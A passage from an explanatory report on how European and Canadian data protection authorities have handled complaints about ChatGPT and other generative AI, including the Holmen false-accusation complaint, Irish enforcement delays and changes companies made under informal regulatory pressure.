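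None of the three complaints appears to have led to a final decision. Holmen's had reached Ireland by June 2025. In March 2026, Christakis reviewed the European cases, including Olejnik's and Schrems's, in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. He knew of no final decision on ChatGPT's launch except the Italian one. A representative of another authority had told him that its decision on OpenAI was ready and would be published soon, but it never appeared.

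The Irish authority also has a reputation for being slow. PPC Land reports that in January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against it in a dispute over a May 2018 complaint about Meta. The article also cites noyb's figure that the authority had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had announced against large companies, although many were under appeal.

### Has pressure worked better than formal decisions?

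Christakis criticises European authorities for publishing more and more guidance on AI while making almost no formal decisions. He also gives examples of informal pressure that worked. Italy's block led to changes in ChatGPT within weeks. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts after discussions with the Irish authority. It resumed almost a year later, after adding better objection forms and output filters. X agreed to stop using Europeans' public posts to train Grok after the Irish authority took it to court in August 2024.

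The Italian case is the most relevant to people who appear in answers. At a hearing in 2024, OpenAI confirmed to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali that it initially had no system for objections from people without an account, and that it introduced one after the authority intervened. The Meta and X cases concern training, so they affect answers mainly by limiting what a model can recall.

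The Canadian investigation also supports Christakis's point. While it was under way, OpenAI introduced the masking tool, selective blocking for public figures, and web searches in response to correction requests. It is harder to say how much the authorities influenced these changes. OpenAI had commercial reasons to add web search, which makes ChatGPT more useful for almost any question, but much less reason to build a tool that removes private people's names from its training text.

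OpenAI now offers a form for objections, but neither OpenAI nor its competitors yet know which measures against false accusations are sufficient under the GDPR. An authority that wants to fine a company will also have to examine carefully whether the company was at fault. A few days before the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon because the authority had not done this, although the court largely upheld the authority's findings that Amazon had broken the law.

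Holmen's complaint is probably the best opportunity for a clear ruling. It relies only on the accuracy principle, the answer was undoubtedly false, and the dispute arose after the Irish authority had gained jurisdiction. The Irish authority would still have to decide what OpenAI could reasonably have done to prevent the answer, a question that neither the Canadian nor the Italian authorities decided.
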